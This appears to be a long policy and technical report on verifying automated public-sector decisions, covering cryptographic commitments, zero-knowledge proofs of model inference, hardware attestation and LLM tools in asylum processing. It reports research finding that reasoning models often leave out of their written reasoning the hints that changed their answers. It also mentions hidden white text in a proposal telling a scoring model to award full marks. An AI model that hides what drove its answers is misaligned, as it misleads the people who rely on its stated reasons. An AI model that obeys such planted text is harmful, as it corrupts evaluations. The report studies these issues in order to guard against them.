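A proof about a benefit model helps a claimant only if the agency used that model in her case. An agency might submit one model for verification and run another, by accident or on purpose. American elections have had this problem. Many jurisdictions require certification of voting software, but *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2016) reports that officials have often used newer, uncertified versions to get extra functions or bug fixes.

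### Why publishing the code is not enough

Kroll and his co-authors consider publishing the source code neither sufficient nor necessary for outsiders to check a decision. Even experts often struggle to predict what a program will do from its code, and the code of a learned model usually shows only how the agency trained it. A claimant who reads the code also can't tell whether that program produced her decision. If the program made a random choice, nobody can repeat it, and if the model updates itself after each case, it will have changed before anyone reads it.

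What people need instead, in their view, is procedural regularity, which means that the agency applied an announced set of rules consistently in every case. It has four conditions:

- The agency used the same policy for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the policy before it knew whom the policy would affect.
- Anyone who has the policy and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- Nobody with an interest in the result controlled any random choice.

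The second condition makes it harder to aim a policy at particular people. A tax office could single someone out without naming them, by giving extra weight to one combination of postcode, sex and month of birth. Early recording works well against this when the applicants are strangers, but less well for a welfare agency, which already knows most of the people it will assess next month. Someone independent therefore still has to read the rule.

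### Sealing the policy

A cryptographic commitment lets an agency fix its policy without revealing it, much as a sealed envelope would. The agency takes the file $m$, adds a long random number $k$ and runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code:

$$c = H(k, m)$$

The agency then publishes $c$ in a reliably dated source, such as a newspaper or an official gazette. Nobody can work out the file from the code, and the agency cannot find a different file that gives the same code. To open the commitment, the agency gives the file $m$ and the random number $k$ to a court, which repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published code. The random number matters most for short files. Without it, if the file contained only "pay" or "refuse", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

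An agency could still commit to a meaningless file, or claim to have lost $k$. A court would know something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could assume the worst, as US courts may when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. An agency could avoid the dispute by depositing the random numbers with a court or auditor at the start.

### Proving that policy A, applied to input B, gives outcome C

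For each decision, the agency makes cryptographic commitments to the policy, the person's data and the outcome. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that applying the policy to the data gives the outcome, without revealing any of the three.

The repaired benefit model from the first example shows roughly how this works. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so the agency multiplies the score by 10,000:

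$$\text{score} = 100{,}000 - 50 \times \text{income} - 6 \times \text{savings}$$

A household with an income of 600 and savings of 2,000 scores 58,000 and gets its money. To prove this, the agency's program does the following:

1. It breaks the calculation into additions, multiplications and lookups in fixed tables, and commits to every number that occurs along the way.
2. It encodes these numbers in polynomials, arranged so that two polynomials are identical if every step is correct. One wrong step makes them differ almost everywhere.
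3. It evaluates both polynomials at a random point that it could not choose, and proves that the results agree. Random masking numbers hide the underlying values.

Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. If the check uses a point chosen at random from $N$ points, a false calculation passes with probability at most $d/N$. If $d$ is a million and $N$ is $2^{124}$, this probability is less than one in $10^{31}$. In practice a hash function picks the random point, so anyone can check the proof later without having taken part.

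These systems calculate with remainders, like a clock on which 13 o'clock is 1 o'clock. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system in which the clock has 2,130,706,433 hours. The faulty version of the benefit model gives a household at both limits a score of −5,000 on the new scale, which on this clock is the same as 2,130,701,433. A carelessly designed proof could therefore make a refusal look like a very high score. To prevent this, Solberg adds limits to every step, so that an equation that holds on the clock also holds for ordinary numbers.

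Suppose a woman receives a refusal letter, the proof and the random numbers for her own data and outcome. She can check that the sealed data are correct, that the sealed outcome matches her letter and that the policy has the published code. Software checks the rest. She learns nothing about the policy, but if she sues, the court can order the agency to open it.

The same proof can also cover a property of the decision. The agency's program could run each case twice, the second time with a different nationality, and prove that the outcome stayed the same. With the earlier model, which refused people with a second nationality and an income above 900 euros, this proof would succeed for the applicant with 1,200 euros but fail for the one with 950. A verifier would have found that fault before the agency decided anyone's case, but the verifier's result applies to only one model file. If the verifier's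 report contains the same commitment as the claimant's proof, the result applies to the model that decided the claimant's case.

### A visa lottery that nobody can fix

Kroll and his co-authors apply these tools to the US diversity visa lottery, which awarded 50,000 permanent visas a year when they wrote. The program was hand-written and followed a public statute. It put the applicants from each country in random order and selected as many from the top of the list as a formula allowed. Some applicants suspected that the government favoured its friends, and winners risked reprisals at home from people who took a visa as proof of secret collaboration. The results first announced for the 2012 lottery were wrong because of programming errors and lax management.

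Publishing everything would not have settled these doubts. The program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would have produced different winners. Applicants also did not want the government to publish their names. The redesign would work like this:

1. Before applications open, the State Department commits to its software and to a secret random number.
2. After they close, it commits to the full list of applications and to the figures for the country formula.
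3. An outside body draws a second random number at a public ceremony.
4. The department opens its own number. The two numbers together form the seed, from which the software calculates every random value it needs.
5. The software combines the seed with each application to give that applicant a place in the order.
6. The department announces the winners, with a proof that the sealed software, sealed applications and seed produce exactly this result.

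Suppose, using single digits, that the department has sealed a 4 and the ceremony produces a 9. The sum is 13, and its last digit, 3, is the seed. If the ceremony is fair, every seed is equally likely whatever the department sealed. Someone who rigs the ceremony, for instance by chilling some of the balls, can't aim for a particular seed without knowing the sealed number. Both sides would have to cheat together to fix the result. The department could still refuse to open its number if it disliked the outcome, so the rules should specify in advance what happens if it refuses.

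The department must seal the list before it learns the seed, because otherwise it could try one false application after another until one won. Sealing the list does not stop the department from adding false entries beforehand. If a country has 9,000 real applicants, 1,000 invented ones and 100 places, about 10 places will go to people who do not exist, and officials could give those places to anyone. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and point to voting research for methods of proving that nobody added entries. More simply, an auditor could draw 30 entries at random and contact the applicants, which in this example would turn up at least one invented person about 96 percent of the time.

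Kroll and colleagues warn that an agency has to build these steps in from the start. If its program did not record the random seed used in a draw, the agency cannot later prove how the draw was made.

### What it costs to prove a model's output

A learned model performs far more calculations than a lottery, and until recently the main objection to proving them was the amount of computation required. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) present ZKMLOps, a framework for audits that use such proofs. In their example, a bank has to show an auditor that an approved model produced its credit scores. The bank commits to the model, including its weights and lookup tables, and to a set of approved inputs. It then sends the auditor a proof that this model gave the stated score on one of those inputs.

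On an Apple desktop processor, generating a proof took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds for an income model with 110 parameters and about 0.7 seconds for a credit network with 7,800. Checking a proof took 0.15 to 0.33 seconds. Image networks with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters all took about 7.8 seconds, because the software padded each calculation to the same size. Running the small models without a proof takes a few millionths of a second, so the proof takes about 100,000 times as long. Even so, an agency could prove 100,000 decisions made with a model like the credit network in about 21 hours on one machine.

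An agency can spend less by proving only a random sample of its decisions. If auditors demand a proof for one decision in 1,000, the average cost per decision is negligible. But if an official secretly used another model for 100 people, the chance that the sample would include any of them is less than 10 percent. Sampling can catch an agency that replaces its model for every decision, but it gives little protection to someone an official has singled out.

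Fairness measures are harder to prove, because the direct method needs a proof for every record in a test set. *FairZK* (2025) avoids this by calculating fairness from the model's parameters and some aggregate information about the inputs. It proved the fairness of a secret model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. But someone outside the agency has to confirm the aggregate information, because a proof based on the wrong population is weak evidence that the model is fair to the people who actually apply.

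Language models are much larger. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method takes only milliseconds, but its proof covers only the values along a path through the network and discloses some of the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model layer by layer, but its times for a model the size of GPT-2 are projections. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) concerns training, which matters if an agency has to show how it obtained its model. Proving the parts of the calculation it covers took 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion.

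Two systems published in November 2026 can prove that a particular language model produced an output. Solberg takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a run of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) through a model with 32 billion parameters. The proof costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself. FlashProve lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it, as Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

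| What the proof covers | Parameters | Proving time | Does the proof hide the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credit decision (Scaramuzza and colleagues) | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds | Yes |
| One image classification (Scaramuzza and colleagues) | 3.5 million | 7.8 seconds | Yes |
| A fairness measure (*FairZK*) | 47 million | 343 seconds | Yes |
| 4,096 tokens of text (Solberg) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | No |
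| 1,024 tokens of text (FlashProve) | 401 billion | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | Yes |

The times come from different machines, and the systems in the last two rows prove different things. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, the one that follows the 1,024. That may be enough when the answer is a single word such as "eligible", but not when the model writes reasons. Solberg's proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops, but it is not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. Each proof also takes up 135 mebibytes, so the proofs for 100,000 decisions would take up about 14 terabytes.

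Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and this version sometimes chooses a different next token from the original. Solberg's version did so at 13.7 percent of positions in a standard text, and FlashProve's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. An agency therefore has to test and approve the whole-number version, which is the one it will run.

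### Letting the hardware vouch for the model

Secure hardware offers a cheaper kind of evidence. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designs a system for a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. Applicants must not see the scoring guide, or they would write for the model, but they need to know that the agency used the approved version. The evaluation has five steps:

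1. The agency hashes the submitted file, converts it to plain text and hashes the text as well. The conversion removes hidden content, such as white lettering that tells the model to award full marks, and records what it found.
2. A protected area of the processor, which even the computer's operator cannot read, loads the model, the scoring guide and the prompt template. The chip hashes all of these and signs the result with a key that leads back to its manufacturer.
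3. The model evaluates the text inside the protected area.
4. Software in the same area signs a bundle that contains the scores, the time and the hashes.
5. The agency stores the bundle in a log that exposes later changes and deletions.

An auditor compares the hash in the chip's signed report, called an attestation, with a public list of approved versions. An applicant can hash her own file and check that the bundle contains the same hash. Both can confirm that nobody changed the scores afterwards. A human panel then reads the proposal and the scores, makes the decision and records where it disagrees with the model.

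The design has a gap at the first step because the conversion to plain text happens outside the protected area. If the converter dropped a page, the chip would still sign a valid bundle, and the auditor would have to repeat the conversion to detect the error. Bicakci also warns that an agency which maintains its own list of approved versions has a conflict of interest, and recommends that an independent body keep the list. The paper gives no performance measurements for such a system.

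In April 2026, Bicakci judged that zero-knowledge proofs required too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters. The November results have made that judgement out of date. It is less clear whether the proofs would keep the scoring guide secret in this use, because the guide is part of the prompt and a proof that hides only the model's weights would not protect it.

### What outsiders have to trust

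| | Zero-knowledge proof | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders must trust | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof | The chip maker, its signing keys and the chip's internal software |
| Added running time | About 40 to 100 times for recent language-model systems, and far more for small models | 1.05 to 2.13 times in older tests on image networks |
| Who can see the model and data | The agency or company that computes the proof | Nobody outside the protected area, unless an attack on the chip succeeds |
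| What the evidence covers | One calculation | The software that a machine loaded, and the results it signed |

Scaramuzza and colleagues acknowledge that a proof changes what people must trust but does not remove the need for trust. Some proof systems, including the two they tested, begin with a setup procedure that produces secret values, and anyone who kept those values could forge proofs. A large quantum computer could also break these systems. The bank in their example accepts the quantum risk because its proofs matter for only five to ten years. A pension dispute can last longer, so a public agency has more reason to choose a system based on hash functions, which avoids both problems but produces larger proofs.

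A single flaw in attestation can affect a great many records. If attackers extracted a chip's signing key, they could produce validly signed reports for software that never ran on that chip. Bicakci suggests using chips from several manufacturers for important decisions.

Scaramuzza and his co-authors also describe a "deployment integrity gap". The bank can prove that the approved model gives the right scores on approved inputs and still run a different model for its customers. They recommend adding attestation of the live system. An agency could also close the gap by giving every claimant a proof about her own case, as Kroll and colleagues propose. The proof would tie the outcome in her letter to the approved model, whichever computer the agency used. This is already practical for small models on tabular records.

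### What a valid proof leaves open

Neither technique shows that the input was accurate. The man whose income the agency recorded as 1,050 euros instead of 950 could receive a valid proof that the approved model produced his refusal. The proof helps him only if he can open the sealed data and see the wrong figure.

An agency can also leave decisions out of the log. If the model's answers vary, an official in the grant system could evaluate a proposal ten times and store only the bundle with the lowest score, which would still carry a genuine signature. To prevent this, the agency could number each application on arrival and publish a rule that every number must lead to exactly one evaluation. Auditors could then look for gaps and compare the log with the payments the agency made. These checks would still miss anyone whom an official turned away before they could apply.

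A proof that the approved model made a decision does not make the underlying policy lawful. The Australian government could have made a cryptographic commitment to Robodebt's averaging formula in 2015 and issued a valid proof with every debt notice, and the debts would still have been unlawful. The commitment would only have made it easier to establish in court which formula was used.

Finally, the techniques verify what the computer produced, not what an official did with it. If a grant panel agrees with the model in 95 of 100 cases, that doesn't show whether the panel read the proposals. If the panel overrules the model to help a friend, the log will still contain a valid proof of the model's score, even though the score played no part in the decision. The agency needs a separate record of the official's decision and reasons.

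### Does a proof that few people can read make an agency accountable?

Most claimants cannot check a zero-knowledge proof themselves, so they have to trust a program to check it, written by experts they have never met. Even the experts have to trust some ordinary software. FlashProve's developers used a computer to prove that their protocol is sound, but they only tested the programs that carry it out. A sceptical claimant could fairly object that she now has to trust cryptographers instead of the agency.

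Courts and watchdogs can check the proof on a claimant's behalf. People rely on audited company accounts in the same way, without reading the ledgers. Kroll and colleagues designed their scheme for this kind of review. Software engineers prefer a complete specification in advance, but legislators often leave courts to settle the meaning of a law later. The two groups can work together if the agency preserves evidence that a court can open when a dispute arises. An auditor can also confirm that a decision was correct without seeing the claimant's medical or tax records.

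This reply is convincing as long as such a body exists and acts. The body needs the legal power to open commitments, the money to hire experts and a checking program that the agency did not supply. Until someone opens a commitment, the agency has promised to answer for its decisions but has not had to do so.

Some doubts also need an answer that ordinary people can follow. A visa lottery winner whose neighbours suspect them of secretly working for the Americans gains little from a proof that only a specialist can check. A public draw that anyone can watch is more likely to persuade the neighbours.

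## What can be verified when a language model takes part in the decision?

Public bodies mostly use language models to assist officials, who have the model's text when they decide. The UK Home Office, which handles asylum claims, has tried two such tools, neither of which recommends a decision. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to more than 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises official information about the claimant's country.

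The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots held between May and December 2024. Officials given AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 percent. Specialists read every summary before an official saw it and removed 9 percent because of inaccurate or missing information. The figures for the AI search tool are based only on users' opinions. Users reported saving 37 minutes per case, and 79 percent of those surveyed were confident that the tool's answers represented the source accurately, but a user who doesn't check the source can be confident in a wrong answer.

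The Home Office found no sign that either tool affected the quality of decisions. For the summaries, this is weak evidence, because the specialists had already removed the worst ones. The pilots were also small, and the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from.

The summarisation tool went into regular use in April 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) reproduces the answer the minister, Alex Norris, gave when asked how the department would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers. He said that officials must read all the evidence and that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions. He did not mention specialists reading each summary first. The duty to read everything protects claimants if officials follow it, but officials have a reason to skim because the tool saves them 23 minutes on a task of about 72. Some of that saving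 may be harmless, since officials told the evaluators that they used the summaries to refresh their memory.

### Why proof over all inputs does not carry over

A property for the summarisation tool might read:

$$\text{fact } k \text{ is in transcript } t \text{ and matters to the claim} \;\Rightarrow\; k \text{ is in the summary of } t$$

This property looks like the earlier ones, but nobody can define "matters to the claim" as a formula. Even "is in the summary" is unclear. If a claimant described a beating by police officers and the summary mentions "problems with the police", people could disagree about whether the summary includes the beating. Alberti and colleagues consider it often impractical, if not impossible, to specify what a model should do with text.

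Local robustness, the usual substitute, also suits text poorly, because inserting the single word "not" can reverse a claimant's account, while a complete rewrite can leave its meaning unchanged. The range of inputs is also vast. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows $10^{60}$ strings of 20 words, and simple questions can't sort these into boxes as they can the inputs of a tree ensemble.

A language model's output can also vary between runs of the same case, because the model usually chooses each word partly at random. If it leaves out a decisive fact in one run out of 20, a tester who runs the case once has a 95 percent chance of missing the fault. An agency can switch off the random choice, but the summary can still be wrong even if it is the same every time.

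Finally, the agency may not control the model. The asylum tool used a model based on GPT-4, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, and suppliers regularly replace their models. A contract can require the supplier to keep one version available, and attestation can help show which version ran. Once the supplier retires that version, the agency needs new evidence about the replacement.

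### The model reads, verified rules decide

An agency can keep the language model out of the decision itself and use it only to read documents. For the benefit with limits of 1,200 euros of monthly income and 5,000 euros of savings, the process could work like this:

1. The applicant sends a letter, payslips and bank statements.
2. The model fills in a form with the household's income and savings, and copies the passage that supports each entry.
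3. An official compares the entries with the documents and corrects them.
4. A hand-written program applies the rules to the form and either decides the claim or refers it to an official.

The agency can prove that the program follows its specification for every possible form. The proof does not cover the model's reading of the documents, so the agency has not verified that the form matches them. If a payslip shows 1,500 euros before tax and 1,150 after, and the model wrongly enters 1,500, the verified program will refuse an eligible household.

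An official can spot that error by looking at the payslip. An omission is harder to notice. Suppose a bank statement shows 7,000 euros, and the applicant mentions in her letter that 3,000 of it belongs to her sister. The model enters 7,000 and copies the line from the statement. The entry matches the copied line, so a busy official approves the form, although the applicant's own savings are below the limit.

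Checking a model's work with a second model costs less than having an official do it, but the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first model misreads 2,000 of 100,000 files. An official who catches nine in ten of the errors leaves 200 people with a wrong form. A second model that repeats the mistake in half of the misread files leaves 1,000. The agency can measure how well either check works by planting known errors in test files and counting how many it misses.

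### Checking an answer against a formal policy

Another design lets the model answer in ordinary language and checks the answer afterwards. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe a service of this kind that Amazon Web Services sells for chatbots:

1. Beforehand, a language model translates the organisation's policy into logical rules, which experts can correct.
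2. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion.
3. A solver searches for a case in which the policy and the premises hold but the conclusion is false.
4. If no such case exists and the three translations agree, the service approves the answer. Otherwise it returns an explanation, such as the conflicting rules or a counterexample.

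An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges 50 dollars, or 75 percent of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40 percent off but pay a 10-dollar processing fee, and tax adds 10 percent. A 70-year-old with 35.40 dollars asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that she cannot. The obvious calculation agrees:

$$(50 \times 0.75 \times 0.6 + 10) \times 1.1 = 35.75$$

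But the park also sells credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission. Using them cuts her discount to 25 percent, which raises the fee to 38.125 dollars. She can pay 15 dollars of this with credits that cost her 9 dollars, and the rest in cash:

$$(9 + 23.125) \times 1.1 \approx 35.34$$

She can therefore get in, and the solver finds this case. Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer and gave plausible but flawed reasoning.

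An and colleagues ran a larger test on 563 questions paired with answers, about two thirds of which were correct. They adapted the pairs from ConditionalQA, a research dataset built on UK government guidance, and ran each one three times because the models' outputs vary. The table compares their service with asking three language models to judge the answer directly, and with LINC, an earlier research system that also uses logic.

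| Method | Approvals that were wrong | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations must agree | 10 of 179 (5.6%) | 14.9% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 27 of 344 (7.8%) | 28.0% |
| Three language models judge, all must agree | 30 of 396 (7.6%) | 32.4% |
| LINC | 1 of 76 (1.3%) | 6.6% |

An and colleagues report 99.4 percent "soundness", by which they mean the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. A service that never approved anything would therefore score 100 percent. That figure may interest a company that runs a chatbot, but about one approval in 18 was wrong, which matters more to a claimant who acts on an approved answer. The service also withheld approval from six out of seven correct answers. The company considers this acceptable because staff can handle those cases, but an agency that adopted the service to save money would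 save little.

The logic reduced the share of wrong approvals only slightly compared with the three judges. Its larger advantage is that it leaves rules and counterexamples for an official to examine. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) points out that a language model's judgement leaves only an opinion. In that paper's test, a model judged whether 206 programs met their specifications and was wrong about 58, mostly because it rejected correct programs. *Position* (2026) likewise distinguishes a solver's verdict, which is sound for the formulas it receives, from a learned judge's verdict, which is only probably right.

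In the Amazon design, neither the translation of the policy nor the translation of the answer is verified. An airline's refund policy caused several errors. It began with the general rule that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and listed exceptions much later. The automatic translation missed that the exceptions override the general rule, so the service labelled a correct answer about denied boarding "impossible". The policy also said a refund was possible after a five-hour delay, but did not make clear whether this covered passengers who travelled anyway. No translator could settle that, so somebody at the airline had to decide.

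On a test of 62 answers, 2 of 13 approvals were wrong before several hours of human corrections, and 0 of 20 were wrong afterward. The share of correct answers approved rose from 25 to 45.5 percent. The improvement is plausible, but even if the 20 approvals were a random sample, finding no errors among them would be compatible with an error rate of up to 14 percent. The team had also run some of the tests while it was making the corrections.

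The chatbot can use the service's explanations to revise a rejected answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent. An agency should be careful with repeated revision, because each new attempt is another chance that a wrong answer could be approved.

### Testing again at every update

Summaries have no rule that a solver could check them against, so an agency has to measure how often they go wrong. It can draw past transcripts at random and ask officials to list the important facts in each before seeing a summary. It can then run the model several times on every transcript and count the transcripts for which any summary omits or distorts a listed fact.

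Again, ruling out an error rate above 1 percent takes about 300 cases without an error. The Home Office's figures imply that a review takes 72 minutes, so the reading alone would take 360 hours. The agency can reuse the lists when the supplier changes the model, but it should add recent cases because new conflicts lead to new kinds of claims.

Comparing versions of a language model is harder than comparing versions of a program that only grants or refuses. With such a program, a tester can rerun old cases and examine only the decisions that changed. A new language model will word almost every summary differently, so someone has to judge whether the meaning has changed too.

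Error rates can also differ between groups. In *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), the campaign group Open Rights Group asks how the errors behind the 9 percent were distributed by nationality and language. The Home Office acknowledged that its pilot was too small to test for different outcomes across all characteristics. The pilot included 334 logged cases with the summarisation tool, so a nationality that made up 5 percent of them would have had about 17 cases. Even if none of those 17 contained an error, the true error rate for that nationality could be as high as 16 percent.

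Testing leaves two things unverified: the officials' judgement of which facts matter, and the model's performance on cases unlike those in the sample.

### When AI writes the proof

Language models are hard to verify, but they are making it much easier to verify other software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a project with a company called Theorem. By comparison, the seL4 team needed about 20 person-years to verify a single operating-system kernel.

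The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to try to make it crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that software turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. The proofs total about 180 million lines. While working on them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes.

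No one could read 180 million lines, but a program can check them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because a small checking program rejects every invalid step and makes the model try again. With summaries, by contrast, a person has to find the errors.

The results cover only 239 entry points into the libraries, on a mathematical model of one type of chip and the Linux operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Faults can also lie in software that the verified program depends on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzz testing a verified compression program and finding a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proof.

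For public administration, the choice of which property to verify matters more than these technical limits. Anthropic could generate its specifications automatically because almost no program should crash. A program that wrongly refuses a benefit keeps running. Its fault is a logic bug, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

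Claude also proved that a compression program in the Linux kernel matches its published technical standard. This is closer to what an agency needs, because the proof concerns what the program should do. An agency with a precise specification of its benefit rules could probably now get such a proof much more cheaply, and repeat it for each software release. Working from compiled code would help with old systems whose source code few people can still read. The agency also wouldn't have to trust the compiler, whereas the seL4 team did. But someone would first have to write the specification from a statute, which is much less exact than a compression standard.

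### From legal text to code, with a model's help

A language model can also draft the specification. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a cautious method for rules about who may use which data. The model only fills in a fixed form for each sentence of the written policy. An ordinary program then turns the forms into rules and links each rule to its source sentence. Automatic checks look for signs of misreading, and a model translates each rule back into English and compares it with the original sentence. A person reviews the flagged rules and accepts or corrects the draft before it takes effect.

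Translating back would catch some errors in the benefit rules. If the model turned "at most 1,200 euros" into "less than 1,200 euros", the translation would differ from the statute. But this check could easily miss the worst error in the earlier example, where the specification used income before tax. The rule would come back as "income is at most 1,200 euros", which matches section 4 of the statute. The mistake appears only when someone reads the definition of income in section 9. Since a person reviews only the rules that the checks flag, a misreading that raises no flag can go straight into use.

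In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a specification from a policy, then a program that checks compliance, and then a proof in Lean that the program agrees with the specification. The proof can expose a programming error, but not a misreading of the policy that appears in both the program and the specification.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses formal rules to control what AI agents may do, and treats the accuracy of those rules as a separate obligation. If the rules leave out a required condition, enforcement "cannot recover the missing intent". The paper recommends checking that every requirement in the written policy has at least one formal rule. This would reveal a section that had been left out of the rules, but not one that had been formalized incorrectly.

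People make the same mistakes without AI. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), a critical review of another company's verified encryption software, describes a formal specification that had computed a different function from the official standard since its first version in August 2024. A completed proof against it would have certified the wrong function. The review also found that this proof was missing. The developers had told the checker to assume the result, but the project's status page listed that part as verified.

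Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the bottleneck. They work for a verification company and so have an interest in the point, but the examples support it. For an agency, lawyers' time then becomes the main expense. An and colleagues' program turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules. At two minutes per rule, reading them once would take about 49 hours, and the reader would still have to consider how the rules interact. To make this easier, the program can display each rule in structured English, using fixed templates instead of a language model so that the English version does not introduce new errors.

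### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

*Formal Reasoning for Intelligent QA Systems* (Pham, Tran and Bui, 2025) summarises recent research as showing that the reasoning language models write out is often unfaithful, closer to a plausible justification than to a record of how the model reached its answer. This matters if an agency wants to use that text as the statement of reasons in a decision letter.

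In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. But the experiment shows that a model can write pages of reasoning and leave out the factor that decided its answer.

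A model's stated reasons can be unfaithful even if every statement in them is true. Suppose a model recommends refusing an asylum claim because the claimant gave inconsistent dates. The dates are inconsistent, so an official who checks the file will find nothing wrong. An auditor then runs the file 20 times with the claimant's real nationality and 20 times with another. The model recommends refusal 13 times with the first and 4 times with the second, and mentions only the dates each time. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, so nationality almost certainly influenced the recommendations.

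A model's written reasoning is still useful for finding mistakes. Anyone with a calculator can check a claim about park fees, and an official can look up whether a provision the model cites exists. An agency can therefore treat the text as a draft to check against the file, but not as evidence of why the model gave its answer.

When verified rules decide a case, the agency can explain the result without the model's account. Its letter can state the confirmed income, the limit and the section that the program applied, because these determined the result. If an official makes the decision, the reasons must be the official's own. When an official signs reasons that a model drafted, the file may record reasoning that nobody followed. Writing down a provisional view before opening the draft would reduce this risk, but it would also take some of the time the tool saves.

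Even an official's honest reasons can be incomplete if they rest on a faulty summary. If the summary omits that the police beat the claimant, an official who relied on it can't explain why that fact carried no weight. The agency should keep the summary in the case file so that the claimant's lawyer can compare it with the transcript.

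## What evidence do laws, courts and auditors ask of public bodies?

The main rules on automated decisions in the European Union, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia call for tests, documents or public disclosure. They do not require a public body to prove mathematically that its model meets a requirement. The public body or its supplier usually checks its own work.

| Rules | Evidence required | Who checks | What can follow a failure |
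|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Tests against thresholds set in advance, and technical documents | The organisation that provides the system, under the eye of national authorities | Orders to correct or withdraw the system, and fines if national law allows them for public bodies |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A published impact assessment, bias tests and, for most systems, peer review | The department and its reviewers | Corrective measures within government |
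| US memorandum M-25-21 | Tests before use, an impact assessment and monitoring | The agency, including staff who did not build the system | The agency must stop using the system or grant itself a waiver |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | A public description of the system | The department | No specific penalty |
| Australia's Privacy Act | A statement in the agency's privacy policy | The privacy regulator | Investigation and enforcement by the regulator |

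### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places most duties on the provider, which is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A welfare agency that builds its own model is a provider, while an agency that buys one is a deployer and has lighter duties.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. One example on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page is a tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud. It is high-risk because a flag can delay or stop a payment, even though a caseworker then takes over. A tool that only summarises medical reports for a caseworker is exempt, on the ground that the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports. It is optimistic to assume that caseworkers will do this, given how much reading time such summaries saved in the British asylum pilot. A benefits agency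 could use a similar tool without meeting the high-risk duties, even though an omission in a summary might decide a claim.

The European Commission's *Recital 12* page confirms that the EU AI Act excludes software that only executes human-written rules, so the Act would not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula.

Before a high-risk system goes into service, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. This wording describes statistical guarantees. A provider could also submit a proof but is not required to. Setting thresholds in advance stops an agency from choosing a flattering measure after seeing the results. However, the provider chooses the thresholds, and the Act requires only that they suit the system's purpose. Similarly, artificialintelligenceact.eu's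 *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use, but gives no number.

The provider must also compile technical documentation. The European Commission lists its contents, which include the measures used to detect discriminatory effects, test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. An auditor can use a signed report to find out who accepted a weak result.

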